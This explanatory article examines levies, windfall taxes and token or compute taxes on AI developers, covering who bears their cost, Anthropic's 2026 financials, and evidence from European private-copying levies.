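# Levies and windfall taxes on AI developers as ways of sharing the gains from AI

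## What there is to share, and how taxes take a share

Levies and windfall taxes on AI developers are ways to take part of the money that artificial intelligence earns and share it with citizens, displaced workers, creators, or countries without a large AI company. An AI developer here means a company that trains and sells advanced AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The term excludes firms that make the chips, rent out the computing power or build products on top of the models. A levy is a compulsory charge on something measurable, such as sales. A windfall tax is a tax on profits above a level that the law treats as normal.

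Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots in 2017, and for years the debate stayed largely theoretical. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the debate's move into politics, citing bills in the US Congress, a data-centre tax in Virginia, and support for redistribution from the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

### Where the money is

Several companies earn money from the text a chatbot produces. A chipmaker sells processors to a cloud provider, which puts them in data centres and rents out the computing power. A developer rents that power to train and run its models, then charges customers for use, usually by the token (a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). Many of those customers are businesses that use the models in their own offices and products. Consumers are at the end of the chain, though many also subscribe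 to a chatbot directly. Some companies, Google above all, fill several of these roles.

In 2026 the big profits are at the top of the chain. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Its operating income, meaning what remains after running costs but before interest and tax, was $77.5 billion, or about 67 cents on every dollar of sales. Amazon Web Services, the cloud division of Amazon, had sales of $45.98 billion and operating income of $17.77 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That is 39 cents on the dollar, and 63 percent of the $28.1 billion that Amazon (2026) earned as a whole. (Not all of it comes from AI; the division also hosts a great many ordinary websites and databases.)

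Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when the company filed to list its shares. Its third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, about twelve times that of a year earlier, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. The company's two main reasons for the loss, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, were $5.0 billion of computing power on expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. The loss overstates the weakness of the business. Excluding the donation charges and the pay that staff receive in shares, the company had an operating margin of 15 percent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

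Most of Anthropic's revenue goes to its suppliers. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.28 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion and that computing and infrastructure for research on future models cost another $9.7 billion. Together these come to about three quarters of revenue. Anthropic has also signed commitments for about $895.4 billion in future spending, nearly all on computing and infrastructure.

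Some of the gain also goes to buyers. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took roughly $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. A bank's or drug company's gain from using the model is harder to see because its accounts don't list it separately. The gain becomes part of the firm's ordinary profit or lowers prices for its own customers. A levy on developers alone would therefore fall on the part of the supply chain that has fast-growing revenue but, so far, hardly any profit.

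### What a tax can measure

Every tax has a base, which is the thing being taxed. The base of a payroll tax, for instance, is wages. Most disagreements about taxing AI are fundamentally about what the base should be.

Corporate income tax takes a percentage of a company's profit, which is its sales minus its costs. A bakery that sells $100,000 of bread and spends $90,000 on flour, ovens and wages pays the tax on $10,000, and a bakery that spends $110,000 pays nothing. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue of options from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. (A company's published accounts differ from its tax return, but both are based on sales minus costs.) US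 law also lets companies deduct past losses from later profits, so developers may pay little tax in their first profitable years too. Their employees do pay tax on their wages, and investors pay when they sell their shares at a gain.

A revenue levy takes a percentage of a company's sales, whatever its costs. At a rate of 3 percent, Anthropic would have owed about $509 million on its third-quarter sales, which would have nearly doubled its operating loss. Such a levy lets a government collect money from AI developers now instead of waiting for them to become profitable, but it takes the most, relative to profit, from the firms with the thinnest margins.

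Economists would prefer to tax rent, meaning the return above what was needed to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would have built a data centre for $10 million a year and it earns them $30 million, the extra $20 million is rent. A tax on that part alone leaves the decision to build unchanged. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives this as the reason theory recommends heavy taxes on rent and, in an ordinary economy, none on the normal return to capital.

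Windfalls are hard to identify because, under uncertainty, a very high return may be the reward for taking a risk that usually ends in a loss. Suppose ten developers each invest $1 billion, nine lose everything and one receives $12 billion. The winner's profit looks like a pure windfall, yet the ten together earned only $2 billion on $10 billion. If the state takes 30 percent of the winner's $11 billion profit and gives the losers nothing, it collects $3.3 billion and the group loses $1.3 billion overall. Nobody who expected these odds and this tax would have invested.

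The remedy is a loss offset, a rule that lets losses reduce tax or earn a refund. In the same example, the state would refund 30 percent of each failed investment, $2.7 billion in all, and keep a net $0.6 billion. If the refunds arrive when the companies spend the money, investors put in $7 billion and get back $8.4 billion, the same 20 percent return as before the tax. The state in effect becomes a silent partner in all ten ventures. Most finance ministries are reluctant to pay refunds to failed companies, but a tax without a full offset is partly a tax on taking risks.

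### The case for sharing the gains

One argument concerns government revenue. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If AI does more of the work, a larger share of the economy's income goes to the owners of machines and models, and a tax system that relies on wages has less income to tax.

Their technical paper puts a ceiling on what labour taxes can raise. Write *a* for the share of output that goes to capital, so that workers receive 1 − *a*. Write *e* for how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay: at *e* = 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay lowers hours by about 5 percent. A tax at rate *t* collects *t*(1 − *a*) of output, but a higher rate also makes people work less. In the model, which holds the stock of capital fixed, output shrinks in proportion to (1 − *t*) raised to the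 power *e*(1 − *a*). Setting the gain from a higher rate against the loss from a smaller economy gives a revenue-maximising rate of 1/(1 + *e*(1 − *a*)). The largest share of output that labour taxes can raise is then

(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)).

Capital's share is about a third today. With *e* at 0.5, an illustrative value, a labour tax could raise at most 50 percent of output, far more than the roughly 25 percent of GDP that all US taxes raise now. If capital's share rose to 80 percent, this ceiling would drop to 18 percent, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 91 percent. Once capital's share passes about 71 percent, even the highest-yielding labour tax would raise less than US taxes do now, and the ceiling goes to zero as the share approaches 100 percent. Doubling *e* to 1 lowers the ceiling to 40 percent at today's capital share and 17 percent at a capital share of 80 percent,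 a smaller change than one might expect.

Korinek and Lockwood make clear that this result is about shares. An economy with such capable machines would probably be much larger, so labour taxes might raise more dollars than now while covering a smaller share of government spending. The result also has little bearing on the next few years, when capital's share will be far below 71 percent unless something very abrupt happens.

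Another worry is that few people own much capital, and the income from it goes to its owners. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group in Washington, warns that a powerful few could profit from knowledge that humanity accumulated over centuries and that AI models now contain. Shareholders can gain from a rise in a developer's value long before the developer has any taxable profit. Amazon booked pretax gains of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake in one quarter of 2025, and such gains generally aren't taxed until the holder sells.

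ITEP's point about accumulated knowledge leads to the claim that other people have already contributed to the product. Ramzanali notes that today's AI builds on decades of publicly funded research. Faivre and Cen add the writers and artists whose work went into training data, often without consent or payment, and the households near data centres whose electricity bills have risen. In their example from Ohio, the utility AEP announced an increase of $27 for residential customers in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. They use such cases to identify three purposes for a tax: to put a price on harm, to compensate the people harmed, and to fund the regulators who are supposed to prevent it.

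These are good reasons for some kind of sharing, but they support different taxes. Public research also contributed to the internet and most modern drugs, and governments recover that investment (when they do) through general taxation. An artist's more specific claim is to payment for a particular use of her work, which a higher corporate tax rate would not provide.

### The case against a special tax

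The sceptics mostly accept that AI's gains should be taxed, but they object to singling AI out. A tax distorts when it changes what people choose to do. If a bank can check for fraud with either an AI model or clerks, a tax on the model may lead it to use clerks even where the model does the job better and more cheaply. A general tax on profit or consumption applies whichever the bank uses, so it doesn't affect that choice.

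In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, published in August 2026 by the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Gordon and Patel argue that a special tax on AI cannot both slow AI down much and raise a lot of money. If it sharply discourages AI use, its base shrinks and it raises little. They would rather improve the taxation of capital income, and they rely on a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner of how AI might change the US budget. In every scenario of that study, AI lowers the federal debt projected for thirty years from now, by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. Debt still reaches about 126 percent of GDP in the best case, compared with 101 percent now. The largest reduction comes in the scenario where workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to people at the top. If ordinary tax rates applied to those gains, debt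 would fall below its present share of GDP.

This finding and Korinek and Lockwood's warning can both be right, though they seem opposed. Korinek and Lockwood's formula covers only labour taxes, while the budget study counts every federal tax and includes the extra growth.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes special taxes on technology, goes further in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) and doubts that the labour tax base is in danger at all. It calculates that labour's share of income, about 57 percent, would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. The share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. ITIF also warns that a tax on computing power would slow productivity growth and push data centres to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

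The calculation is a fair reason to doubt a sudden collapse, but a weaker reason to doubt a gradual shortfall, because revenue can rise every year in dollars and still fall behind the cost of pensions and health care, which tends to grow with the economy. The 73-year record is evidence about the future only if AI resembles earlier machines, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

A harder problem for the sceptics is that the general taxes they prefer are not reaching much of this income. Ramzanali reports effective federal tax rates for 2025 of 7.9 percent at Alphabet, 3.6 percent at Meta, 2.4 percent at Microsoft and 1.4 percent at Amazon, against a statutory rate of 21 percent. One reason is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of new equipment at once instead of over its working life, and these companies are buying a lot of equipment. Gordon and Patel would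 reasonably say that this is an argument for fixing the general system. But a country that hosts none of these companies cannot fix it, because corporate tax goes mainly to the places where companies book their profits.

Korinek and Lockwood take a position in between. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which the article discloses.) As labour income shrinks, they would shift the weight of taxation to consumption. Raising all of today's US revenue that way would take a rate of about 37.5 percent. Taxes on AI services fit this approach when they fall on final consumers, while a tax on chips or data centres would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Exempting business use makes economic sense but gives up a lot of revenue. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers paying by use, so a token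 tax of this design would miss at least four fifths of the company's sales.

### Four existing templates

Most proposals for taxing AI draw on one of four instruments: copyright levies, digital services taxes, windfall taxes, and taxes on computing power or tokens. A copyright levy pays creators for uses they cannot license one by one, and the classic example is the private-copying levy on recording devices. With a digital services tax, a country taxes the revenue of large digital companies that have users there. The Windfall Clause is a voluntary version of a windfall tax, in which a developer promises in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Taxes on computing power or tokens are the newest of the four and the only ones designed with AI in mind.

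| Template | What is taxed | Who pays | Who receives | In force today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-copying levy | Sales of devices and media for copying | Makers and importers | Authors, performers and producers, through collecting societies | Yes, in many European countries |
| Digital services tax | Revenue linked to a country's users | Large digital companies | The treasury of the users' country | Yes, in several European countries |
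| Windfall tax | Profit above a "normal" level | Firms with exceptional profits | The treasury, sometimes with a fixed purpose | Yes, on energy companies; Britain introduced one in 2022 |
| Compute or token tax | Chips, computation, energy or tokens | Data-centre operators, developers or users | The treasury or a special fund | Mostly proposals; Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use |

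A company can pass a levy on to its buyers by raising prices. How much of the levy buyers end up paying depends on the market in which the company sells.

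## Who bears the cost of a levy on AI developers

The law can determine which company pays a levy to the government, but not who ultimately bears the cost. A developer that owes a levy can raise its prices, push its suppliers to charge less, hold down pay, or earn less for its shareholders. Economists call the final distribution of the cost the incidence of the levy, and the part that buyers bear through higher prices the pass-through. Faivre and Cen point out that the law imposes a sales tax on the shopper and the shop sends the money to the government, but the two may share the cost.

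### Many competing sellers

Who bears the cost of a levy is easiest to work out where many sellers offer the same product, as in part of the AI market. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so several hosting companies may sell access to the same model, and none can charge much more than the others.

Suppose tokens sell for $1.00 per million and the government introduces a levy of 10 cents per million. If the buyers' price rises by *x* cents, hosts receive 10 − *x* cents less than before. Buyers use fewer tokens because they pay more, hosts supply fewer because they receive less, and the price settles where the two reductions are equal.

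The size of each reaction is an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Let *D* be the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number, and *S* the elasticity of supply. On a price of one dollar each cent is 1 percent, so buyers cut their use by *D* × *x* percent and hosts cut their supply by *S* × (10 − *x*) percent. Setting these equal gives

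*x* = 10 × *S* / (*S* + *D*).

The fraction *S*/(*S* + *D*) is the pass-through of any small per-unit levy in a competitive market. If hosts can easily rent more chips, *S* might be 4. With *D* at 1, buyers then pay 8 cents more and hosts receive 2 cents less. If chips are so scarce that *S* is only 0.25, buyers pay 2 cents more and hosts receive 8 cents less. The side that can more easily change its plans bears less of the levy. The split is the same whichever side sends the money to the government. If buyers had to send the 10 cents, hosts in the first case would have to drop their price to 98 cents, and buyers would again pay $1.08 in total.

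### One seller

The leading developers don't sell identical products, so each has some freedom to choose its price. The extreme case is a single seller. Suppose it sells *Q* = 100 − *P* units at a price of *P*, and each unit costs *c* to supply. Its profit, (*P* − *c*)(100 − *P*), is zero when *P* equals *c* or 100 and largest halfway between, so the seller charges (100 + *c*)/2.

Now the government takes 10 percent of revenue. The seller keeps 0.9*P* on each unit, and its profit becomes

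(0.9*P* − *c*)(100 − *P*) = 0.9 × (*P* − *c*/0.9)(100 − *P*).

The 0.9 in front scales the profit equally at every price, so it does not change which price is best. The seller therefore sets its price as if its unit cost had risen from *c* to *c*/0.9.

| Unit cost | Price | Units sold | Levy collected | Seller's profit | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 250 | 2,500 → 2,250 | 0 |
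| 20 | 60 → 61.11 | 40 → 38.89 | 238 | 1,600 → 1,361 | 44 |
| 80 | 90 → 94.44 | 10 → 5.56 | 52 | 100 → 28 | 35 |

(The buyers' loss counts both the higher price and the units that they no longer find worth buying.)

A seller with no unit cost resembles a company that sells downloadable software, for which one more copy costs almost nothing. It absorbs the whole levy, because it already charges the price that brings in the most revenue, and that price also maximizes the 90 percent of revenue it keeps. A seller with a unit cost of 20 passes on about 18 percent of the levy on each unit, and one with a unit cost of 80 passes on about 47 percent. Even so, this last seller loses the largest share of its profit, 72 percent, and its sales fall by almost half.

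The seller and buyers also lose more in total than the government collects. In the middle row, the seller loses 239, slightly more than the levy raises, and buyers lose another 44. A seller with pricing power already charges more than its cost. The levy raises the price further, and some sales that would have benefited both sides don't happen.

A fixed charge of 5 per unit adds 5 to the cost of every sale, so it raises the price by 2.50 in all three rows, including the one with no unit cost. A software seller would thus pass on half of a fixed charge and none of a percentage tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax set as a percentage of the token bill. Buyers would bear more of a tax set at a fixed number of cents per million tokens than of a percentage tax.

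A tax on profit doesn't move the price at all. With a unit cost of 20 and a 25 percent profit tax, the seller keeps 1,200 of its 1,600 profit at a price of 60. At a price of 65 it would make 1,575 and keep 1,181. Whatever price gave the largest profit before the tax still does so after it, and the owners bear the full amount. (A profit tax can still discourage risky investment, which may affect prices years later.)

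The example assumes straight-line demand for convenience, and its results depend on that assumption except for a seller with no unit cost. If buyers instead always cut their purchases by the same percentage when the price rises by 1 percent, the seller's best price is a fixed multiple of its unit cost. A 10 percent revenue levy then raises the price by 11 percent, and buyers pay the whole levy, however large the profit margin. The rows for sellers with a unit cost show the mechanism, but their exact percentages are illustrative.

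### Where the leading AI models fit

An AI model costs money every time someone uses it, and much of that money goes on high-bandwidth memory, a fast and scarce kind of memory chip. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that serves investors, explains that a model can read a whole prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the entire model and the conversation so far from that memory. Anthropic's Opus models accordingly cost customers five times as much per token written as per token read. An AI developer will therefore pass on to its customers at least part of a levy that a software company would absorb.

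How much of a levy reaches customers depends on the cost of one more use compared with its price. Serving customers took only about 15 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which suggests that this cost is low. But Sacra, which researches technology companies, calculates that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times total spending on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents of spending per dollar of revenue. Sacra warns that this ratio does not measure gross margin because it includes more than the cost of serving customers. Much of the rest is training, which costs the same however many people use the model.

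The cost that matters for pricing is probably well above 15 cents, at least in late 2026. In the third quarter, about half of Anthropic's computing spending went to short-term contracts, at prices far above those in its long-term ones. If serving another customer means renting another machine on those terms, the cost of serving that customer is the price of the most expensive machine rather than the average price.

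As a rough estimate, a 3 percent revenue levy would lead a single seller facing straight-line demand to raise its price by about 0.2 percent if serving cost 15 percent of the price. The seller would then pass on 8 percent of the levy. If serving cost 58 percent of the price, it would raise the price by 0.9 percent and pass on 30 percent. If demand instead had a constant percentage response to price, the price would rise by 3.1 percent and buyers would pay the whole levy. The data to narrow this very wide range don't exist yet, and Irwin and colleagues list pass-through among the questions that economists still have to model. The nearest measurements come from other products, such as copying devices and online advertising. Some advertising platforms added a surcharge to their bills after countries introduced digital services taxes.

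Competition between developers raises pass-through if all of them owe the levy. Suppose four sellers share the market in the example above, each with a unit cost of 20 and deciding how much to sell. The price is then 36 instead of 60, and a 10 percent revenue levy raises it to 37.78. The four sellers pass on 47 percent of the levy, compared with 18 percent for the single seller, because they have less profit to absorb it.

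The evidence on how hard developers compete is mixed. Anthropic has been cutting its prices, and Kahn stresses that its customers can leave at any time. Many are large enough to bargain. Sacra counts more than 11,900 that spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, together supplying 74 percent of revenue. PitchBook notes that a price cut reduces the developer's margin unless better hardware or fuller use of the machines offsets it.

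Other evidence suggests that AI developers have pricing power. In May 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* described customers who accepted higher costs. According to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which a company in an all-out price war would struggle to achieve. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, expects pricing power to grow as the technology becomes essential and the market concentrates. His computer model normally holds the rent of AI's owners at about an eighth of output, which he considers cautious. If the rent rises with automation, it reaches about a quarter. Owners with that much rent could absorb a large levy and still have good reason to sell. Overall, the leading developers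 in 2026 look like a handful of sellers with some pricing power and substantial costs, so buyers would probably pay a large minority of a broad levy, perhaps more.

If customers have good untaxed alternatives, a developer that raises its price loses business, so it has to absorb most of the levy. Shareholders then bear the cost, as many supporters of a levy would want, but some customers move to untaxed companies. Wossnig, for example, reports the commentator Dave Friedman's objection that taxing domestic providers amounts to subsidising foreign ones. Customers can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, which leaves no sale of model access to tax. Irwin and colleagues treat these self-hosted models as an unsolved problem for a token tax.

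Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which can in turn pass on as much of the added cost as their own markets allow. The Economic Forces newsletter essay *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) warns that a tax on computing power would raise costs for drug companies, weather services and accountants. Economists generally advise against taxing businesses' inputs for this reason. For most of these firms, the increase would be small. If a firm spends 2 percent of its budget on AI services and their price rises by 3 percent, its costs go up by 0.06 percent.

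Whether pass-through is a flaw depends on the levy's purpose. Faivre and Cen note that a tax meant to discourage a harmful activity works partly through higher prices, which reduce demand. If the purpose is to share developers' gains with the public, higher prices mean the public pays for some of its own share.

### Suppliers, staff and shareholders

A developer can also try to shift a levy backwards, onto the companies and people it pays. Suppose developers compete for a fixed number of chips, and any of them can make $3.00 of sales from an hour on one chip, with no other costs. Competition pushes the rent for the chip up to $3.00 an hour. A 3 percent levy on sales leaves a developer only $2.91 from that hour, so the rent falls to $2.91. The chip's owner bears the entire levy, even though the developer pays it to the government.

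This only works if every bidder owes the levy. If developers whose sales aren't taxed are still willing to pay $3.00, the rent stays at $3.00, and the taxed developer either loses 9 cents an hour or gives up the chip. Chips sell on a world market, so a levy in one medium-sized country would hardly affect their price, but a levy on sales in the United States, or in many countries at once, could have a larger effect.

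Chipmakers with margins like NVIDIA's can afford to cut prices, but they will do so only if demand falls. PitchBook describes the makers of AI data centres as competing for the same scarce memory. With so many buyers waiting, a modest levy might reduce unmet demand without lowering prices.

Long contracts delay any shift of a levy's cost to suppliers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of infrastructure agreements in the company's first filing and reports that 70 percent of that sum is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the capacity. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion of all the commitments Anthropic had made by the end of September 2026 falls due within a year. A new levy would leave those bills unchanged. Anthropic has also started to buy chips itself for some data centres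 that other companies run, and Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. A company that has already paid for its chips cannot recover a later levy from the chipmaker.

Some suppliers would bear part of the cost even if their sales were unaffected, because they own stakes in the developers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* finds that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is one of its investors. A levy on OpenAI might reduce the value of Microsoft's stake without affecting its income from computing contracts. Amazon is also both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it.

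How much of the levy falls on staff depends on where else they could work. An accountant at an AI developer can earn roughly the same at a bank, so a developer that cut her salary would lose her. A researcher who knows how to train the largest models is worth far more to a few AI companies than to anyone else. If all of those companies owe the levy, each can offer her a bit less without losing her, but if one is exempt, her pay probably won't fall. Staff paid partly in shares also bear some of the owners' losses.

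Economic Forces argues that workers in general would bear the cost. If investors can earn the same return in another country, they build fewer data centres in the taxed country until the return on the remaining ones recovers. Workers there then have less equipment, produce less and earn lower wages. This is a standard result for taxes on capital that can move, and it applies most directly to a tax on chips or data centres. It applies much less to a tax on rent, since investors who earn more than they require have no reason to leave. The argument also concerns average wages. Where AI mainly replaces people, fewer data centres could raise the pay of those it would have replaced.

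Shareholders bear whatever part of the levy the company can't pass on. Suppose investors expect Anthropic to earn 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales in the long run. A 3 percent revenue levy that it couldn't pass on would take a tenth of that profit, and the company's value would fall by about a tenth as soon as investors expected the levy to last. That would be a loss of $180 billion on the $1.8 trillion at the low end of the valuations that Tully reported before the listing. Anyone who bought shares afterwards would pay the lower price and earn a normal return, so the cost of a permanent levy would fall mainly on those who held shares at that point.

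### The bill for Anthropic

Wossnig lists a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use among the proposals of 2026 and attributes it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table below applies that rate to all of Anthropic's revenue and assumes that the company absorbs the whole levy. For comparison, the last row shows a tax on operating profit at the US corporate rate of 21 percent, ignoring losses from earlier years. Figures are in millions of dollars.

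| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 | 33,242 |
| Operating profit or loss | 974 | −567 | −1,260 |
| 3% revenue levy | 347 | 509 | 997 |
| Result after the levy | 627 | −1,076 | −2,257 |
| 21% tax on operating profit | 205 | 0 | 0 |

In the third quarter, Anthropic would have owed the levy despite losing money, while a profit tax would have collected nothing. In the second quarter, its only profitable one of the past seven according to MarketWatch, the levy would have taken 36 percent of operating profit. Losses in the first and third quarters exceeded that profit, so a profit tax on the nine months as a whole would also have raised nothing.

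Anthropic could easily pay the levy. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and a quarter's levy is about a third of 1 percent of that. It also took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. A smaller developer with the same thin margins and no such reserves would find the levy much harder to pay, and might have to raise its prices or stop selling some of its products.

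A 3 percent levy on revenue raises the same amount as a 21 percent profit tax when taxable profit is 14.3 percent of revenue, and at higher margins the profit tax raises more. Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin was well below that point as reported, at −3 percent, and just above it on the adjusted figures. A government could let developers subtract the levy from their profit tax, which would make the levy a minimum payment. Once a developer's profit tax exceeded its levy, the levy would no longer add to its tax bill or give it a reason to charge customers more.

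## Copyright levies, from blank tapes to AI models

Copyright levies are the oldest of the four templates. According to *The Levy Runs Dry* (Poort, 2013), Germany introduced the first in 1965, on sound and video recorders, after a series of rulings by its highest civil court. Most of Europe followed. Sixty years later, scholars, politicians and one AI developer want to adapt the idea to AI.

### How a private-copying levy works

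Copying a CD to play in the car is a reproduction, and copyright gives authors, performers and record companies control over reproductions. They cannot negotiate with every household, so the law permits the copy and collects a payment elsewhere.

Article 5(2)(b) of the EU's 2001 Information Society Directive allows member states to let people copy works for private, non-commercial use if rights holders receive "fair compensation". The directive doesn't require countries to permit private copying or to fund the compensation through a levy. In 2014 Britain allowed some private copying without compensation, reasoning that sellers already include the value of copying in their prices. The High Court quashed the exception a year later because the government's evidence did not show that rights holders would lose almost nothing.

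Most member states chose a levy. A law or negotiated agreement lists the devices and blank media covered. For each unit sold in the country, the manufacturer or importer pays a fixed sum or a percentage of the price to a collecting society, which distributes the money among rights holders. Negotiators usually base the tariff on surveys of how much people copy. If the average phone ends up holding 60 copied songs, and each copy costs rights holders 5 cents in lost sales, fair compensation would be €3 per phone. The 5 cents is the harder number to defend, since many people who copy a song they own would never have bought it twice.

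Several rulings of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, have set the limits of the system. The first arose when SGAE, a Spanish collecting society, sued a shop called Padawan for levies on blank discs and MP3 players. The Court ruled in 2010 that countries must calculate compensation from the harm that the copying exception causes to authors (quoted in Poort 2013, *Copyright levies*). A levy must also be linked to presumed private copying. The Court accepted the presumption that private buyers of copying devices use them to copy. The exception covers only private individuals, so a levy on companies' equipment has no basis.

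A seller often doesn't know whether a buyer is a company. In Amazon v Austro-Mechana (2013), an Austrian collecting society claimed levies on blank media that Amazon had sold to customers in Austria. The Court let countries charge the levy on all such media at their first sale, provided that sellers have real difficulty telling private buyers from businesses and that business buyers have an effective right to a refund. Austrian law also sent half of the revenue to social and cultural institutions instead of paying it to individuals. The Court accepted this as long as the institutions really benefit the people entitled to compensation and don't discriminate among them. Several proposed AI levies would spend the money in the same way.

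In 2016 the EU Court of Justice rejected a Spanish scheme that paid compensation for private copying out of the general state budget, because the scheme could not ensure that people who copy would bear the cost. In Austro-Mechana v Strato (2022) it extended the private copying exception to copies that people store with a cloud provider, but countries need not charge the provider if levies on phones and computers already compensate rights holders. Both rulings rest on the principle that the person who copies should pay. Countries may charge manufacturers instead because this is more practical and manufacturers can pass the levy on to buyers.

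### Revenue, rates and refunds

Kretschmer's *Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (2011), a report for the UK Intellectual Property Office, says that levy collections in the EU rose from €173 million in 2001 to €568 million in 2004, then fell to €415 million in 2009 as blank discs disappeared from shops. New levies on phones and tablets have since reversed the fall. DIGITALEUROPE's *The 60-Year Copyright Levies Saga* (2024) puts the total at more than €1 billion a year, or a little over €2 per inhabitant. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies and wants to replace the levies, but it took the figure from a 2020 study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, which receive the money.

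Twenty-two member states charge levies on devices, at very different rates. In DIGITALEUROPE's example, a smartphone with 128 gigabytes of storage carries a levy of €3.25 in Spain and €15.50 in neighbouring Portugal. The association also added up the levies on the 14 devices of a four-person household and on the equipment of a firm with 249 employees:

| Country | Household (€) | Firm with 249 employees (€) |
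|---|---|---|
| Germany | 147.60 | 5,083.95 |
| France | 131.60 | 3,816.00 |
| Greece | 84.50 | 4,852.00 |
| Italy | 75.40 | 3,537.90 |
| Austria | 73.60 | 2,206.00 |
| Spain | 45.36 | 2,440.92 |
| Netherlands | 32.80 | 2,105.10 |
| Estonia | 31.00 | 1,948.00 |
| Finland | 0 | 0 |

(Finland compensates rights holders from its state budget.)

Differences in harm cannot plausibly explain this spread. The Portuguese surely don't copy almost five times as much as Spaniards, and Kretschmer concluded in 2011 that no underlying concept of harm accounted for the variation. Tariffs depend a lot on bargaining. Collecting societies first asked for more than €35 per smartphone in Germany and more than €70 in Sweden, and settled for less.

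Levy revenue hasn't followed the amount of copying either. A Finnish government survey reproduced by DIGITALEUROPE shows that private copying fell from 548 million files in 2012 to 188 million in 2023, as people moved to streaming. Finland is only one country, but streaming has spread everywhere. European levy revenue has still more than doubled since 2009.

The right to a refund works badly. DIGITALEUROPE reports that refund rates for business buyers in 2020 were 18 percent in Spain, 4 percent in Italy, 2.8 percent in Belgium and 0.7 percent in France. It describes the French figure inconsistently, once as a share of the refunds businesses were owed and once as a share of all levies collected. Poland and Greece offer neither refunds nor exemptions. The table's last column therefore mostly shows charges that shouldn't exist under Padawan.

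The levies are also expensive to administer. A company selling several kinds of device in Greece may receive 72 invoices a quarter from 18 collecting societies. The Austrian Chamber of Commerce, whose members pay the levy, calculated that handling a €2.50 levy on a smartphone costs companies an average of €11.

### Whether levies made devices dearer

Kretschmer also tested pass-through directly for his report. In April 2011 his team collected the lowest online prices for identical products in 20 countries, some with levies and some without. The products were Hewlett-Packard printers, Apple's iPod Touch music player and three tablet computers.

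The cheaper printer, an Officejet 4500, carried a levy of €12 in Germany and none in the Netherlands, and both countries charged the same rate of value-added tax (VAT). It cost €68 in Germany and €70 in the Netherlands. In Britain, which also had no levy, it cost the same as in Germany. Kretschmer concluded that manufacturers or retailers in this market absorb the levy.

His figures for a second printer, a LaserJet, suggest instead that buyers paid most of the levy. With a levy of €40, it cost €174 in Germany, against €141 in the Netherlands. With a levy of about €37, it cost €173 in Austria, against €144 in Britain, which had the same VAT rate and no levy. However, the same printer cost only €119 in Italy, which also had Britain's VAT rate and no levy, so prices differed by €25 for unrelated reasons. Belgium had the highest levy, about €57. The printer cost only €131 online there, but €180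 in shops.

Kretschmer found a correlation of 0.84 across countries between the price of the 64-gigabyte iPod Touch and the total of VAT and levy, and took it as a sign that Apple could pass on its higher costs. But this correlation overstates the evidence, because VAT is a percentage of the price, so a more expensive iPod carries more VAT whether or not Apple passes on the levy. In his figures, the correlation between price and the levy alone is about 0.5, and it drops to about 0.2 without Sweden, which had both the highest levy and the highest price. The device cost €353 in France, which had a levy of €15, and €349 in the Netherlands, which had none.

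Levies don't seem to have delayed new products. Apple launched the first iPad on the same day in May 2010 in Germany, France and Italy, which could charge a levy on it, and in Britain, which could not.

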